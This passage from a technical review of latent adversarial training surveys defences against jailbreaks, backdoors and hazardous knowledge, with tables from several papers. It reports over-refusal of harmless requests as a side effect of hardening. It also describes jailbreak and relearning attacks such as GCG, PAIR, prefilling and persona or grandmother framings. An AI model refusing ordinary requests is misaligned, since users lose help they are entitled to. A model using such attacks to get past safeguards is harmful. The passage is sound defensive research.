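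Sheshadri and colleagues used the fine-tuning loss for Llama-2 and the KL penalty for Llama-3. They explain that fine-tuning a model on answers worse than the ones it already gives makes it worse, and that this is more likely with a more capable model. They report that the KL penalty generally did better and helped capable models keep their abilities, but they give no side-by-side figures.

The KL penalty preserves the original model's faults as well as its strengths, so the ordinary requests should exclude any that the original answers badly. The penalty also requires an extra forward pass through the original model. If training uses adapters, this pass doesn't need a second copy of the weights, because switching the adapters off recovers the original model.

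*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* combines the two forms, giving the fine-tuning loss a weight of 1 and the KL penalty a weight of 0.5. The toward and away terms each have a weight of 1. It computes the toward term without the perturbation δ, so only the away term trains the model under attack.

The data should suit the task. To remove backdoors, Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model to prefer the more helpful answer in each pair. For unlearning hazardous knowledge by lowering the probability of hazardous text, they used encyclopedia articles and general instructions.

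### Published settings

The table lists settings from five papers. A dash means the paper gives no value. "Steps" is the number of PGD steps per search, the learning rate is for the weights, and "updates" is the length of training as each paper describes it.

| Source and task | Model | Perturbed layers | ε | Steps | Learning rate | Updates | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues, text generation | Llama-2-7b-chat | 4 | several | – | – | 10,000 examples | – |
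| Sheshadri and colleagues, jailbreaks | Llama-2-7b-chat | 8, 16, 24, 30 | by sweep | – | – | – | – |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, backdoors | Five backdoored models | 4, 12, 20, 28 | by sweep | – | – | 1,024 steps | – |
| Assogba and colleagues, jailbreaks | Four models, 2–9 billion parameters | Embedding, 8, 16, 24 | 6.0 | 16 | 0.00008 | 500 steps | Rank-64 adapters |
| *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, leaks | Ministral-8B, Gemma-2-9b, OLMo-2-7B | Four, by depth | 2.0 | 8 | 0.00005 | 60 steps, 2 updates each | Rank-64 adapters |
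| *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, film reviews | Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 1.0 | 8 | 0.00001 | – | All |
| Same paper and task | Qwen-2.5-3B | 8 | 1.5 | 8 | 0.00002 | – | All |
| Same paper and task | Pythia-1.4B | 4 | 0.5 | 8 | 0.00002 | – | All |

Learning rates range from 0.00005 to 0.00008 in the papers that train adapters and are a few times lower in the one that trains all the weights. Training length varies much more. For a chat model with 7 to 9 billion parameters, a reasonable first attempt would use four layers spaced across the model's depth, 8 to 16 PGD steps, rank-64 adapters, a learning rate of about 0.00005 and a KL penalty. Most of the tuning effort can then go into the perturbation bound.

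In the film-review runs, the adversary perturbs only the last 20 tokens of the text because the attacks used for testing add a string at the end. That setting is unsuitable if a developer doesn't know where an attacker will add text.

### A cheaper variant

*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, which dates from July 2026, also proposes a variant called LAT-ReFT that reduces the cost of both loops. It freezes all of the model's weights and learns a correction to the activations at one layer. For an activation *h*, the corrected version is

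*h*′ = *h* + *R*ᵀ(*Wh* + *b* − *Rh*)

The matrix *R* defines 64 directions in activation space, and *Rh* is the part of the activation *h* that lies along them. The correction replaces this part with *Wh* + *b* and leaves the rest unchanged. Training adjusts only *R*, *W* and *b*, which together contain about 524,000 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B, equal to 0.0066% of the model's parameter count.

The correction has to cover more than the last token. Although a classifier reads its answer from the last token's activation, attention in later layers carries the attack there from earlier tokens. The paper proves that this can happen even when the correction restores the last token perfectly. On Pythia-1.4B, the token-swapping attack GCG succeeded 61% of the time when the correction covered only the last token and 26% when it covered the last 20.

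The correction also worked much better in an early or middle layer than in a late one, presumably because the attack had already spread through many layers by the later ones. Using more directions also helped. On Llama-3.1-8B, GCG succeeded 94% of the time with 4 directions, 56% with 32 and 15% with 64.

To reduce the computation needed to find δ, LAT-ReFT searches on a pruned copy of the model and then applies δ to the full one. The copy lacks a quarter of the neurons in the feed-forward networks that follow each attention step. To choose which neurons to remove, LAT-ReFT multiplies each neuron's activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, then sums the absolute values over a sample of training text. It removes the neurons with the lowest totals.

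This ranking is essential. On Pythia-1.4B, GCG's success rate was 26% when the search used the full model and 33% when it used the pruned copy. When a quarter of the neurons were removed at random instead, the success rate was 95%, close to the 97% for a model with no defence. Removing half of the neurons by the same ranking raised the success rate to 89%, so there is little room to prune further.

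Compared with standard LAT, the full LAT-ReFT method cut computation per step by 16% on Llama-3.1-8B, 31% on Pythia-1.4B and 41% on Qwen-2.5-3B. It also cut peak memory by 57% to 74%, which may matter more to someone with a single small GPU. But it protected less well on film reviews, where GCG's success rate rose from 2% to 15% on Llama, from 10% to 26% on Qwen and from 14% to 33% on Pythia. On Qwen, an attack that tries random strings succeeded 38% of the time, up from 6%. On Pythia, though, LAT-ReFT protected better when the task was sorting spam from ordinary email. GCG succeeded 8% of the time, compared with 29% against standard LAT.

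All of these tests used classifiers, and the attacks added ten tokens. A chat model produces its answer from a new last token at every step, so it isn't clear which positions the correction would have to cover. The savings in computation should carry over to chat models, but nobody has shown that the robustness does.

### Signs of trouble

The away term can produce invalid numbers that stop a training run. The risk is greatest in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, because it rounds any probability above about 0.998 to 1. A targeted adversary is optimized to make harmful tokens that probable. The usual remedies are to compute the loss in 32-bit arithmetic, cap it, and skip any update whose gradient is not finite.

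If the loss jumps around without settling, more ordinary data may help. Sheshadri and colleagues found that alternating LAT with ordinary fine-tuning was key to stable training. They also tried combining LAT with R2D2, which trains against attacks written in text, but gave up because training was unstable. A lower learning rate is also worth trying, especially on larger models.

In unlearning, an adversary that is too strong can prevent the model from forgetting anything. Sheshadri and colleagues saw this with representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which trains a model to turn its activations on hazardous text, at one chosen layer, into a fixed random vector. When they perturbed the activations two layers before the chosen one, the model failed to unlearn unless they used a smaller perturbation bound. They got the best results by perturbing the layer immediately before the chosen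 one.

A fall in general ability is easy to miss if developers test only knowledge. In the experiments by Assogba and colleagues, LAT lowered Gemma-2-9b's MMLU score only from 72.3 to 70.5, but its score for following instructions fell from 81.1 to 25.7. Developers should also test instruction following and fluency during training. If either drops, they can lower ε, give the benign loss more weight or go back to an earlier saved version. They should test that version for safety too, because Casper and colleagues found that, with some settings and stopping points, LAT left a backdoor more firmly in place than before.

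## Hardening a model against jailbreaks

Chat models already refuse most plainly worded harmful requests. Developers harden them against jailbreaks so that they also refuse harmful requests in unfamiliar forms. Sheshadri and colleagues tested LAT on Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and both models became much harder to jailbreak. On Llama-2, though, most of the improvement came from training against an embedding-space adversary, before they added the latent one. Several later papers use their method as a baseline.

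### The experiment on Llama-2

Each training example consists of a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal, all written by language models. The requests are plain, of medium length and modelled on those in AdvBench. None is a jailbreak, so the adversary has to supply the effect a jailbreak would have on the activations.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama-2 in four ways. The first, plain refusal training, uses the toward and away terms with no adversary. The second, R2D2 (robust refusal dynamic defense), adds token strings that GCG has optimised to defeat the refusal. The third perturbs the embeddings, as Xhonneux and colleagues do. The fourth perturbs both the embeddings and the residual stream at four layers, and the paper presents this combination as LAT.

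They trained each version three times with different random seeds and tried six attacks: direct requests, requests rewritten by a second model (PAIR), prefilled answers, two searches for token strings (AutoPrompt and GCG), and many examples of compliance combined with a GCG string. Of the four versions, only R2D2 was trained on any of these jailbreaks. The figures below are percentages, except in the last row, which gives the number of forward and backward passes relative to refusal training.

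| | Original model | Refusal training | R2D2 | Embedding adversary | Embedding and latent adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.4 | 45.6 | 44.1 | 44.8 | 45.4 |
| MT-Bench | 63.3 | 63.2 | 56.9 | 62.2 | 58.6 |
| Harmless requests answered | 97.6 | 93.6 | 93.8 | 94.4 | 96.2 |
| Attack success: direct request | 0.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Attack success: PAIR | 17.7 | 12.2 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
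| Attack success: prefilling | 27.7 | 10.6 | 7.3 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| Attack success: AutoPrompt | 8.2 | 11.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Attack success: GCG | 16.8 | 21.0 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Attack success: many-shot with GCG | 20.8 | 10.2 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Relative compute | 0 | 1 | 6,558 | 9 | 9 |

Refusal training alone was a weak and erratic defence. It helped against prefilling and many-shot prompts, but GCG and AutoPrompt succeeded slightly more often than before. The GCG figure had a standard error of 10.4 points over three runs, which implies a standard deviation of about 18 points. With both adversaries, the standard error was 0.4 points. That difference matters as much as the averages to a developer who trains a model only once.

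R2D2 beat the combined adversaries only on AutoPrompt, by 0.6 points, and it lowered the MT-Bench score further. It also took more than 700 times as many passes. It used only about 36 times as many GPU hours, because a GPU can run many of GCG's candidate strings at the same time, though each counts as a separate pass. R2D2 still needed eight GPUs, while the other versions needed one.

### What the latent adversary contributed

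Averaged over the six attacks, the success rate was 15.2% for the original model and 11.2% after refusal training. The embedding adversary reduced it to 1.7%, and adding the latent adversary reduced it to 1.1%. The embedding adversary therefore accounts for about 9.5 of the 10 percentage points gained over refusal training.

Most of the remaining differences are within the noise. For example, the latent adversary lowered the success rate of prefilling attacks from 4.3% to 2.9%, but the standard errors are 2.1 and 1.3 points. The fall for GCG, from 1.9% to 0.7%, is more reliable, with standard errors of 0.3 and 0.4 points. The clearest change is the drop in MT-Bench score from 62.2 to 58.6, about five times the standard error of the difference, so the latent adversary probably made the model's ordinary answers worse.

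Perturbing the embeddings and all four layers together took no extra passes, because one backward pass gives the gradients for all of them. But changing the embeddings also changes the early layers' activations, so those layers can't be computed once and reused while only the later ones are rerun.

Latent perturbations may still be useful, for two reasons. First, the embedding adversary had already cut the success rate of most attacks to nearly zero, which left little room for improvement, and harder attacks might have revealed a difference between the two versions. Second, the experiment did not include a version with only the latent adversary, so we can't tell whether it would have worked as well by itself. Results for ReFAT suggest that it might have, since that method alters only hidden activations and came close to targeted LAT in the comparison by Chen and colleagues.

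Any trial of LAT should include an embedding-only run. If the latent perturbations don't improve on it against the attacks that matter to the developer, the simpler method is preferable. Later papers do not always separate latent perturbations from embedding perturbations. For example, when Assogba and colleagues used LAT as a baseline, they perturbed the embeddings along with three hidden layers.

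### The experiment on Llama-3

Sheshadri and colleagues compared refusal training alone on Llama-3 with refusal training plus two adversaries, one perturbing the embeddings and the other the latent activations. Adding the adversaries cut the success rates of PAIR and GCG by more than three quarters and that of prefilling by half, while the MMLU score fell by 2.6 points. They did not train a Llama-3 version with only the embedding adversary, so it is unclear how much of this was due to the latent one.

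Refusal training was far more effective on Llama-3 than on Llama-2. It lowered the average success rate over the six attacks from 19.6% to 6.0%, and adding the adversaries lowered it further to 1.8%. Refusal training therefore produced about three quarters of the total improvement on Llama-3, compared with less than a third on Llama-2. One possible reason is that Llama-2 generated the refusals in the training set, so it already produced refusals of that kind and training on them may have changed Llama-3 more. The two experiments also used different benign losses, which could have contributed to the difference.

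PAIR is an exception to this pattern. Refusal training raised PAIR's success rate from 8.9% to 14.3%, while cutting the success rate of direct requests from 8.6% to zero. A developer who tested only direct requests would have thought the model completely safe, even though it had become more vulnerable to PAIR.

Prefilling remained the most successful attack on both hardened models. This is not surprising, since the adversary perturbs only the prompt, while prefilling supplies the start of the answer. The researchers also jailbroke the hardened Llama-3 with manually written prompts, for instance by presenting a question about Molotov cocktails as curiosity about history. A second automatic grader counted more attacks as successful, but the differences between the methods were similar.

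### What training on one kind of text attack misses

R2D2 did well on Llama-2, but results on another model show how much the defence can depend on the attack used in training. Mazeika and colleagues introduced R2D2 in *HarmBench* (2024), a framework that runs many attacks on many models. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded against their R2D2 model and two models without the defence. TAP is similar to PAIR but explores several rewrites at once. PAP rewrites a request using persuasion techniques, and AutoDAN evolves new jailbreaks from human-written ones.

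| Attack | Llama-2-7b-chat | Zephyr-7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 32.5 | 69.5 | 5.5 |
| AutoPrompt | 15.3 | 60.5 | 5.5 |
| AutoDAN | 0.5 | 75.0 | 17.0 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 0.8 | 66.0 | 13.6 |
| PAP | 2.7 | 32.9 | 24.3 |
| PAIR | 9.3 | 58.8 | 48.0 |
| TAP | 9.3 | 66.5 | 60.8 |

The R2D2 model resisted GCG far better than Zephyr or Llama-2 did, as one would expect since it was trained on GCG attacks. But PAIR and TAP succeeded against it nearly as often as against Zephyr, and at least five times as often as against Llama-2.

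The R2D2 model's resistance to an attack is better explained by whether the attack rewords the request than by whether it uses gibberish or fluent English. The model did much better than Zephyr on AutoDAN and human-written jailbreaks, which are fluent but, like GCG, leave the original request intact and put other text around it. PAIR, TAP and PAP, by contrast, reword the request. R2D2 apparently taught the model to recognise a harmful request surrounded by strange text, but not the same request reworded. One result fits this explanation less well. When another model wrote a prompt from scratch, without refining it, the success rate was 60.0% on Zephyr and only 7.2% on the R2D2 model.

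An attack's success rate after training also depends on how well the model resisted the attack before. In the experiment by Sheshadri and colleagues, PAIR succeeded only 6.5% of the time against Llama-2 trained with R2D2, but Llama-2 already resisted PAIR fairly well before that training. Any claim that a defence reduces an attack's success rate to a few per cent should include the rate before training.

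### Adding more varied text

Training against perturbed embeddings or activations is not limited to one kind of string, and it defended against PAIR better than R2D2 did on the same model. It still depends on the prompts from which each search for a perturbation starts. For example, LAT did little to reduce the success of prompts that Hu and colleagues generated with a diffusion model. Their method, DAT, trains on prompts of that type while an adversary perturbs the embeddings, and it blocked about two thirds of them.

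DAT's lead was much smaller on attacks that neither method had trained on. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, DAT led targeted LAT by less than 2 points out of 100 on all three models, and the difference on Llama is too small to show which method is better. DAT had a clearer advantage in usefulness, since every model refused fewer harmless requests after DAT than after LAT.

MixAT, which Dékány and colleagues proposed in 2025, also combines text with continuous perturbations. According to Fu and Wang, it trains on both jailbreak prompts and perturbed prompt embeddings. These should complement each other, because a text jailbreak puts the model in a state that a real user could produce, while a gradient search finds weaknesses that nobody has written a prompt to exploit. Hu and colleagues' results support the combination, because training on diffusion-written prompts without an adversary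 left their model vulnerable to an attack that tries many random variations.

The main question for such a combination is how to generate the adversarial text. Running GCG at every step would require most of the compute that R2D2 uses. Generating a fixed set of varied prompts beforehand avoids this, but the prompts don't adapt as the model changes. Combining methods can also make training unstable, as happened when Sheshadri and colleagues added LAT to R2D2.

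### Circuit breakers

The main alternative that works on activations without an adversary is circuit breakers, a 2024 method by Zou and colleagues. It changes the model's activations on harmful text so that later layers cannot use them to continue the text, rather than teaching the model to refuse. The defence should not depend on how an attacker words the request, because the model still has to represent the harmful content in order to write it.

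As Assogba and colleagues implement it, training updates low-rank adapters to minimise

*c<sub>s</sub>* · max(0, cos(*h<sub>s</sub>*, *h<sub>s</sub>*\*)) + *c<sub>r</sub>* · ‖*h<sub>r</sub>* − *h<sub>r</sub>*\*‖

where *h<sub>s</sub>* is an activation on harmful text, *h<sub>r</sub>* is an activation on ordinary text, and the asterisk marks the activation of the original model on the same text. The left-hand term starts at its highest value, since the two activations are identical and their cosine is 1. It falls as they diverge and reaches zero when they are at right angles, after which there is nothing to gain from turning further. The right-hand term keeps the activations on ordinary text where they were, and so does the job of a benign loss.

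The weights of the two terms change during training:

*c<sub>s</sub>* = α(1 − *t*/2*T*) and *c<sub>r</sub>* = α*t*/2*T*

where *t* is the current step. If *T* is the total number of steps and α is 10, the value used for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the weights are 10 and 0 at the start, 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through, and 5 each at the end. Training thus begins by disrupting the harmful activations and only gradually starts to protect the ordinary ones.

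The loss does not specify what the model should do instead of answering. In the two-number model from the worked example, the harmful request has activation (2, 1), and the original weights refuse it with probability 0.88. Turning this activation to (−1, 2) brings the left-hand term to zero and lowers the probability of refusing to 0.73. Turning it to (1, −2) satisfies the loss equally well but lowers the probability to 0.27. A real model can do more than refuse or comply, and an activation at right angles to the usual one often leads to broken text, which is harmless but less helpful than a clear refusal.

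Circuit breakers need much less computation than LAT because they have no inner loop. Each text needs one extra forward pass, with the adapters switched off, to get the original activations. The method resembles RMU, the unlearning method that maps activations on hazardous text to a fixed random vector, but circuit breakers only require the new activation to differ in direction from the original.

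Sheshadri and colleagues worked on LAT at the same time and left a comparison to later research. A developer could in principle combine the two by searching for perturbations that restore the harmful activations and training the adapters to disrupt those activations despite the perturbations.

### A comparison with circuit breakers and steering

Assogba and colleagues compared LAT with circuit breakers in a 2026 paper that mainly tested their own defence. They used four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, 808 harmful requests from StrongREJECT and AdvBench, and twelve jailbreaks that need no adaptation to the target model. They kept only jailbreaks that had succeeded at least 30% of the time on at least one of the models. Six are wrappers, which place the request inside a template such as an instruction to play an unscrupulous character. The other six rewrite the request, for example by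 citing an expert's approval. The researchers also ran a thirteenth jailbreak, PAIR, separately.

CC-Delta leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a fixed vector to the activations at one layer whenever the model runs. It finds this vector with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that translates each activation into a much longer list of numbers, called features, nearly all of which are zero. For Llama-3.1-8B, the list has about 131,000 entries. Researchers train sparse autoencoders in the hope that each feature, unlike an entry in an ordinary activation, will stand for a single recognisable concept.

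The program records the features on the tokens of a harmful request, first alone and then inside a jailbreak template, and subtracts one set from the other. It repeats this for 2,020 pairs and keeps the features that shift consistently in one direction. It then ranks them by

*R* = |median shift| / (standard deviation of the shift + a small constant)

A feature that typically shifts by 1 with a standard deviation of 1 therefore ranks above one that shifts by 2 with a standard deviation of 4. The vector reverses the average shift of the top-ranked features. In effect, CC-Delta adds a protective vector, whereas LAT trains the model to withstand harmful ones.

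On Llama-3.1-8B, CC-Delta and LAT made the model similarly safe, but steering with CC-Delta preserved far more of its usefulness. On the other three models, LAT was safer than CC-Delta at any setting. Circuit breakers generally came last because they reduced the fluency of answers almost to zero on every model except Llama.

That verdict on circuit breakers is too harsh. The fluency test used the models' answers to harmful requests, which circuit breakers are meant to disrupt. Utility is the average of three scores, so a fluency of zero can lower it by up to 33 points even if the model answers ordinary requests perfectly. Assogba and colleagues also trained for longer than Zou and colleagues had recommended, because the shorter schedule did not change the harmful activations enough in these models. The extra training may have done further damage.

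The same test also makes LAT's worst result look worse than it is. Of the 48.3 points of utility that Llama lost, 22.7 came from fluency on harmful requests, which would matter to few users. But another 22.4 came from the instruction-following test, and that is a real loss to anyone who uses the model.

The comparison also favours CC-Delta in some ways and LAT in others. CC-Delta trained on five of the twelve fixed jailbreaks, while LAT trained on none. But the fine-tuned methods used about twice as much training data, and the requests in LAT's training set were modelled on AdvBench, which also supplied most of the test requests. CC-Delta was also tuned separately for each model, whereas LAT used the same bound, layers and number of steps throughout. Since LAT is sensitive to these choices, the results are better evidence of how it performs with borrowed settings than of how it could perform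 with careful tuning.

Even when LAT is well tuned, CC-Delta has the advantage that a developer can change the strength of its vector, or the number of features behind it, without retraining. To change LAT's balance between safety and usefulness, the developer has to repeat the run with another bound or go back to an earlier saved version. Adding the CC-Delta vector takes less than a tenth of a millisecond per token. But the method needs a sparse autoencoder for the model, and anyone who downloads the model can leave the vector out. LAT changes the weights, so it suits a model that other people will run, as long as they don't want to undo those changes.

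### What hardening costs in usefulness

Later papers report larger side effects from LAT than Sheshadri and colleagues, who described them as minimal. In their tests, the hardened Llama-3 answered 99.8% of harmless requests, compared with 100% for the original. When Chen and colleagues trained the same base model with targeted LAT, it refused 38.4% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench, up from 10.0%.

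For the earlier test, GPT-4 wrote harmless requests in the style of the harmful ones, and a program searched the answers for stock phrases of refusal. The original Llama-3 refused none of these requests, so the test could detect only fairly crude over-refusal. OR-Bench is harder, since even the original model refused a tenth of its requests. It therefore better indicates how a model would respond to, say, a nurse who asks about lethal doses. The training runs may also have used different settings, which could explain part of the gap.

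The loss of instruction following is harder to explain, because LAT's adversary never targets it. One clue is that when Assogba and colleagues strengthened the steering in CC-Delta, instruction-following scores fell roughly in proportion to the gain in safety, while MMLU scores hardly changed. Many jailbreaks are elaborate instructions to adopt a persona, give two answers or reply in a particular format, and a model that is less likely to follow unusual instructions will resist them. Any defence that makes a model less compliant in general may therefore cause some loss of instruction following. The loss need not be large, since Qwen lost little on the instruction test after LAT, though it was also the least safe of the four models.

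### Larger models

All the LAT experiments in this section used models with public weights and fewer than 10 billion parameters. One of Sheshadri's co-authors was at Anthropic and most of Assogba's were at Apple, but their experiments did not test a commercial assistant.

Making a model larger does not seem to be enough to make it robust to jailbreaks. *HarmBench* tested Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and GCG succeeded 32.5%, 30.0% and 37.5% of the time, respectively. PAIR succeeded 9.3%, 15.0% and 14.5% of the time on the same models. Among the Qwen chat models, PAIR's success rate fell from 50.2% at 7 billion parameters to 46.3% at 72 billion, but the rate for human-written jailbreaks rose from 24.6% to 37.8%. These models are from 2023, and developers have changed their safety training since.

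Computation is unlikely to be the obstacle to trying LAT on such models. If the ratio of passes stays the same, hardening a 70-billion-parameter model takes about nine times as much computation as ordinary refusal training, which is little compared with pre-training. The side effects are harder to predict. A more capable model has more abilities that clumsy fine-tuning can damage, and the same settings that left Qwen-2.5-7B almost intact badly damaged a Llama model of nearly the same size. Scaling the method up will probably require a new search for the perturbation bound.

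## Unlearning hazardous knowledge

A model that refuses to explain how to make a virus more infectious may still contain the information. Unlearning aims to remove the knowledge itself, so that a jailbreak has little to extract. The usual test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li and colleagues released in 2024. Its questions on biology and cybersecurity cover facts that are close to dangerous knowledge but harmless enough to publish. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing gives a score of 25%. The aim is to lower a model's score to about that level while keeping its other abilities intact.

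Training uses a "forget set" of text on the hazardous subject and a "retain set" of ordinary text. In biology, the forget set consists of research papers and contains no multiple-choice questions, so a lower WMDP score means that the effect of training on papers has carried over to answering questions.

### Gradient ascent with an adversary

Ordinary training makes a text more likely, and gradient ascent reverses this by moving the weights to make it less likely. Sheshadri and colleagues use a version built on the away term from their refusal training. For a forbidden text with tokens *t*<sub>1</sub>, *t*<sub>2</sub>, … and an ordinary text with tokens *s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub>, …, the losses are

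attack loss = −Σ log *P*(*t<sub>j</sub>* | *t*<sub><*j*</sub>, δ)

forget loss = −Σ log(1 − *P*(*t<sub>j</sub>* | *t*<sub><*j*</sub>, δ))

retain loss = −Σ log *P*(*s<sub>j</sub>* | *s*<sub><*j*</sub>)

where *t*<sub><*j*</sub> stands for all the tokens before the *j*-th. The adversary minimises the attack loss, and the weights minimise the sum of the other two. The program also alternates these steps with ordinary fine-tuning on instructions, without δ.

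As in refusal training, the away term has almost no effect on tokens that are already unlikely, so the adversary matters most once the model seems to have unlearned the text.

### RMU with an adversary

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the activations on hazardous text toward one random vector. With the adversary present, its loss is

loss = (1/*L*) Σ ‖*h*(*t*) + δ − *c*·*u*‖² + α (1/*L*) Σ ‖*h*(*s*) − *h*\*(*s*)‖²

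The first sum runs over the tokens of a hazardous text and the second over those of an ordinary one, and *L* is the number of tokens. *h* is the activation at the chosen layer, and *h*\* is the same activation in a frozen copy of the original model. *u* is a random unit vector, fixed throughout training. For Zephyr-7B, *c* is 6.5 and α is 1,200. If the first term reached zero, the later layers would receive the same activation for every token of a hazardous text. The second term keeps the activations for ordinary text close to those of the original model.

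The adversary uses the same attack loss as in gradient ascent and acts only on the forget set. It is therefore trained to restore the text, while the model is trained to move its activations toward a target vector. RMU trains only the chosen layer and the two before it. The formula adds δ at the chosen layer, which would leave no trained layer after it. The experiments add δ one layer earlier, so the chosen layer can learn to counteract it.

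### Results on Zephyr-7B

Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B scored 62.5% on the biology questions and 43.2% on the cyber questions. Gradient ascent lowered the biology score to 37.4%, and adding the adversary lowered it to 26.9%, close to guessing. RMU lowered the cyber score to 28.4%, or 24.4% with the adversary. The RMU result is more reliable because the difference made by the adversary is about three and a half times its standard error over three runs, compared with slightly less than twice for gradient ascent.

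Adding the adversary to RMU lowered MMLU by 1.2 points and AGIEval, a collection of exam questions, by 2.1, while adding it to gradient ascent raised both scores. But gradient ascent alone did far more damage to general ability than RMU. It lowered AGIEval from 39.5% to 30.2%, and the adversary recovered only 1.9 of those points.

### The relearning test

Sheshadri and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge. They drew two examples at random from the forget set, trained the unlearned model on them for up to 20 updates, and kept the best score from tests after 5, 10 and 20 updates. Two documents can't contain the answers to a thousand questions, so most of what a model regains this way must have remained in it after unlearning.

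| | AGIEval before relearning | Biology after relearning | Cyber after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model (never unlearned) | 39.5 | 62.5 | 43.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 30.2 | 63.0 | 42.2 |
| Gradient ascent with LAT | 32.1 | 55.4 | 40.0 |
| RMU | 35.8 | 50.3 | 35.0 |
| RMU with LAT | 33.7 | 43.0 | 31.0 |

They summarise the results as the share of the lost score that relearning restored:

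share recovered = (score after relearning − score after unlearning) / (original score − score after unlearning)

Gradient ascent with LAT lowered the model's biology score by 35.6 points, from 62.5 to 26.9. Relearning raised it to 55.4, restoring 28.5 points, or 80% of the loss. Without LAT, unlearning lowered the score by 25.1 points and relearning restored 25.6, or 102%, so the model ended slightly above where it had started. Averaged over both methods and both subjects, relearning restored 74.7% of the loss without LAT and 59.9% with it.

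These percentages make LAT look more resistant to relearning than it was. In the biology example, the LAT model regained more points than the model trained without LAT (28.5 against 25.6). For RMU on the cyber questions, both models regained 6.6 points, but the share of lost points regained fell from 45% to 35% because the LAT model had lost more during unlearning. In these two cases, LAT deepened the initial unlearning but did not reduce the number of points regained.

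The final score matters more to an attacker than the share. It was 2.2 to 7.6 points lower with LAT in all four comparisons. No difference reaches twice its standard error, so the case for LAT depends on all four having the same sign. Even with LAT, an attacker with two documents could restore most of Zephyr's biology score after unlearning by gradient ascent.

### Forgetting Harry Potter

The same team's Harry Potter experiment builds on *Who's Harry Potter*, a 2023 method by Eldan and Russinovich that trains a model only on the generic version of the books. The team's baseline adds the away term to this method, and LAT then adds the adversary to the baseline. The team also used this experiment to try out whitening.

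GPT-4 measured the model's remaining knowledge of Harry Potter by grading its continuations of passages from the books from 0 to 3 for details that the prompt had not supplied. The "familiarity" score is the average after counting a grade of 3 as 1, a grade of 2 as 0.2, and lower grades as 0. For example, if one of ten continuations gets a 3 for naming Hogwarts unprompted, two get a 2 for bringing up wizards, and the rest get lower grades, the score is 14%.

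Four further tests were attempts to extract the knowledge. One used Spanish translations of the prompts. Another framed the prompt as a request for help on behalf of a user whose grandmother used to read the books aloud. The third added a three-paragraph summary of the series to the prompt, and the fourth added the first ten lines of the first book. All figures are percentages.

| | MMLU | Spanish | Jailbreak | Summary | Opening lines |
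|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 46.7 | 68.3 | 46.3 | 57.5 | 70.5 |
| *Who's Harry Potter* | 46.3 | 4.0 | 5.9 | 7.1 | 3.7 |
| With away term | 45.6 | 3.8 | 6.6 | 11.6 | 3.2 |
| With away term and LAT | 43.9 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 2.8 |

The away term alone had no clear benefit, and the model trained with it showed more familiarity with the books after reading a summary than the 2023 version did. Adding the adversary reduced familiarity in all four tests, although the change for the opening lines is well within the noise. It also slightly lowered the MMLU score. All four tests change only the prompt. Nobody fine-tuned these models to see whether their knowledge of the books would return, so the low scores can't be compared with the relearning results on WMDP.

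### A close relative: latent adversarial unlearning

Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, used nearly the same procedure to make models forget famous people such as Stephen King. They call it latent adversarial unlearning. The adversary perturbs the residual stream at layer 4 and takes six steps per search.

They combined the adversary with plain gradient ascent and with negative preference optimisation (NPO). Plain gradient ascent raises the loss *L* on the forbidden text without limit, which can wreck the model. NPO pushes less hard as the loss grows. In Yuan and colleagues' notation, it minimises

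−(2/β) log(1 + (*L*/*L*\*)<sup>β</sup>)

where *L*\* is the loss of the frozen original model. With β = 1, the push is only a fifth as strong when *L* is nine times *L*\* as when the two are equal. The adversarial version replaces *L* with the lowest loss that the adversary can reach.

The table gives scores on questions about the person the model should forget and on questions about related subjects it should still know. The scores measure how closely the wording of the model's answer matches the correct one, from 0 to 100. The NPO versions here include a KL penalty on retained text.

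| | Llama-3-8B, forget | Llama-3-8B, related | Llama-3.1-8B, forget | Llama-3.1-8B, related |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.9 | 87.6 | 66.2 | 72.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 79.8 | 52.4 | 41.4 |
| Gradient ascent with adversary | 57.2 | 74.0 | 30.2 | 24.3 |
| NPO | 45.4 | 77.6 | 41.4 | 71.6 |
| NPO with adversary | 19.5 | 69.4 | 20.7 | 63.0 |

The adversary helped most with NPO, where it more than halved the score on the forgotten person but lowered scores on related subjects by 8 to 9 points. Scores for reasoning, truthfulness and fluency hardly changed. The damage from unlearning therefore falls mainly on neighbouring knowledge, and a broad test such as MMLU can miss it. On Llama-3.1, gradient ascent alone had already removed much of that neighbouring knowledge, and adding the adversary removed more.

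The team also varied the set-up on one Llama-3 model. Perturbing early layers worked best, and perturbing late layers made almost no difference. Perturbing the embeddings did not help, whereas in the jailbreak experiments on Llama-2 the embedding adversary produced most of the improvement. Too many or too few search steps weakened unlearning. Even with no search steps, a small random perturbation gave better unlearning than no perturbation, so some of the benefit may come from noise. A comparison with random perturbations of the same size would show how much.

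Yuan and colleagues attacked the unlearned models by searching for strings that made them output the knowledge unlearning was meant to remove, much as GCG searches for jailbreak strings. Models trained with NPO alone answered around 40% of the questions without any attack and 55.2% with the strings, an increase of at most about 15 points. The increase was roughly half as large for models trained with the adversary. The team did not test relearning.

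### Tampering with the model

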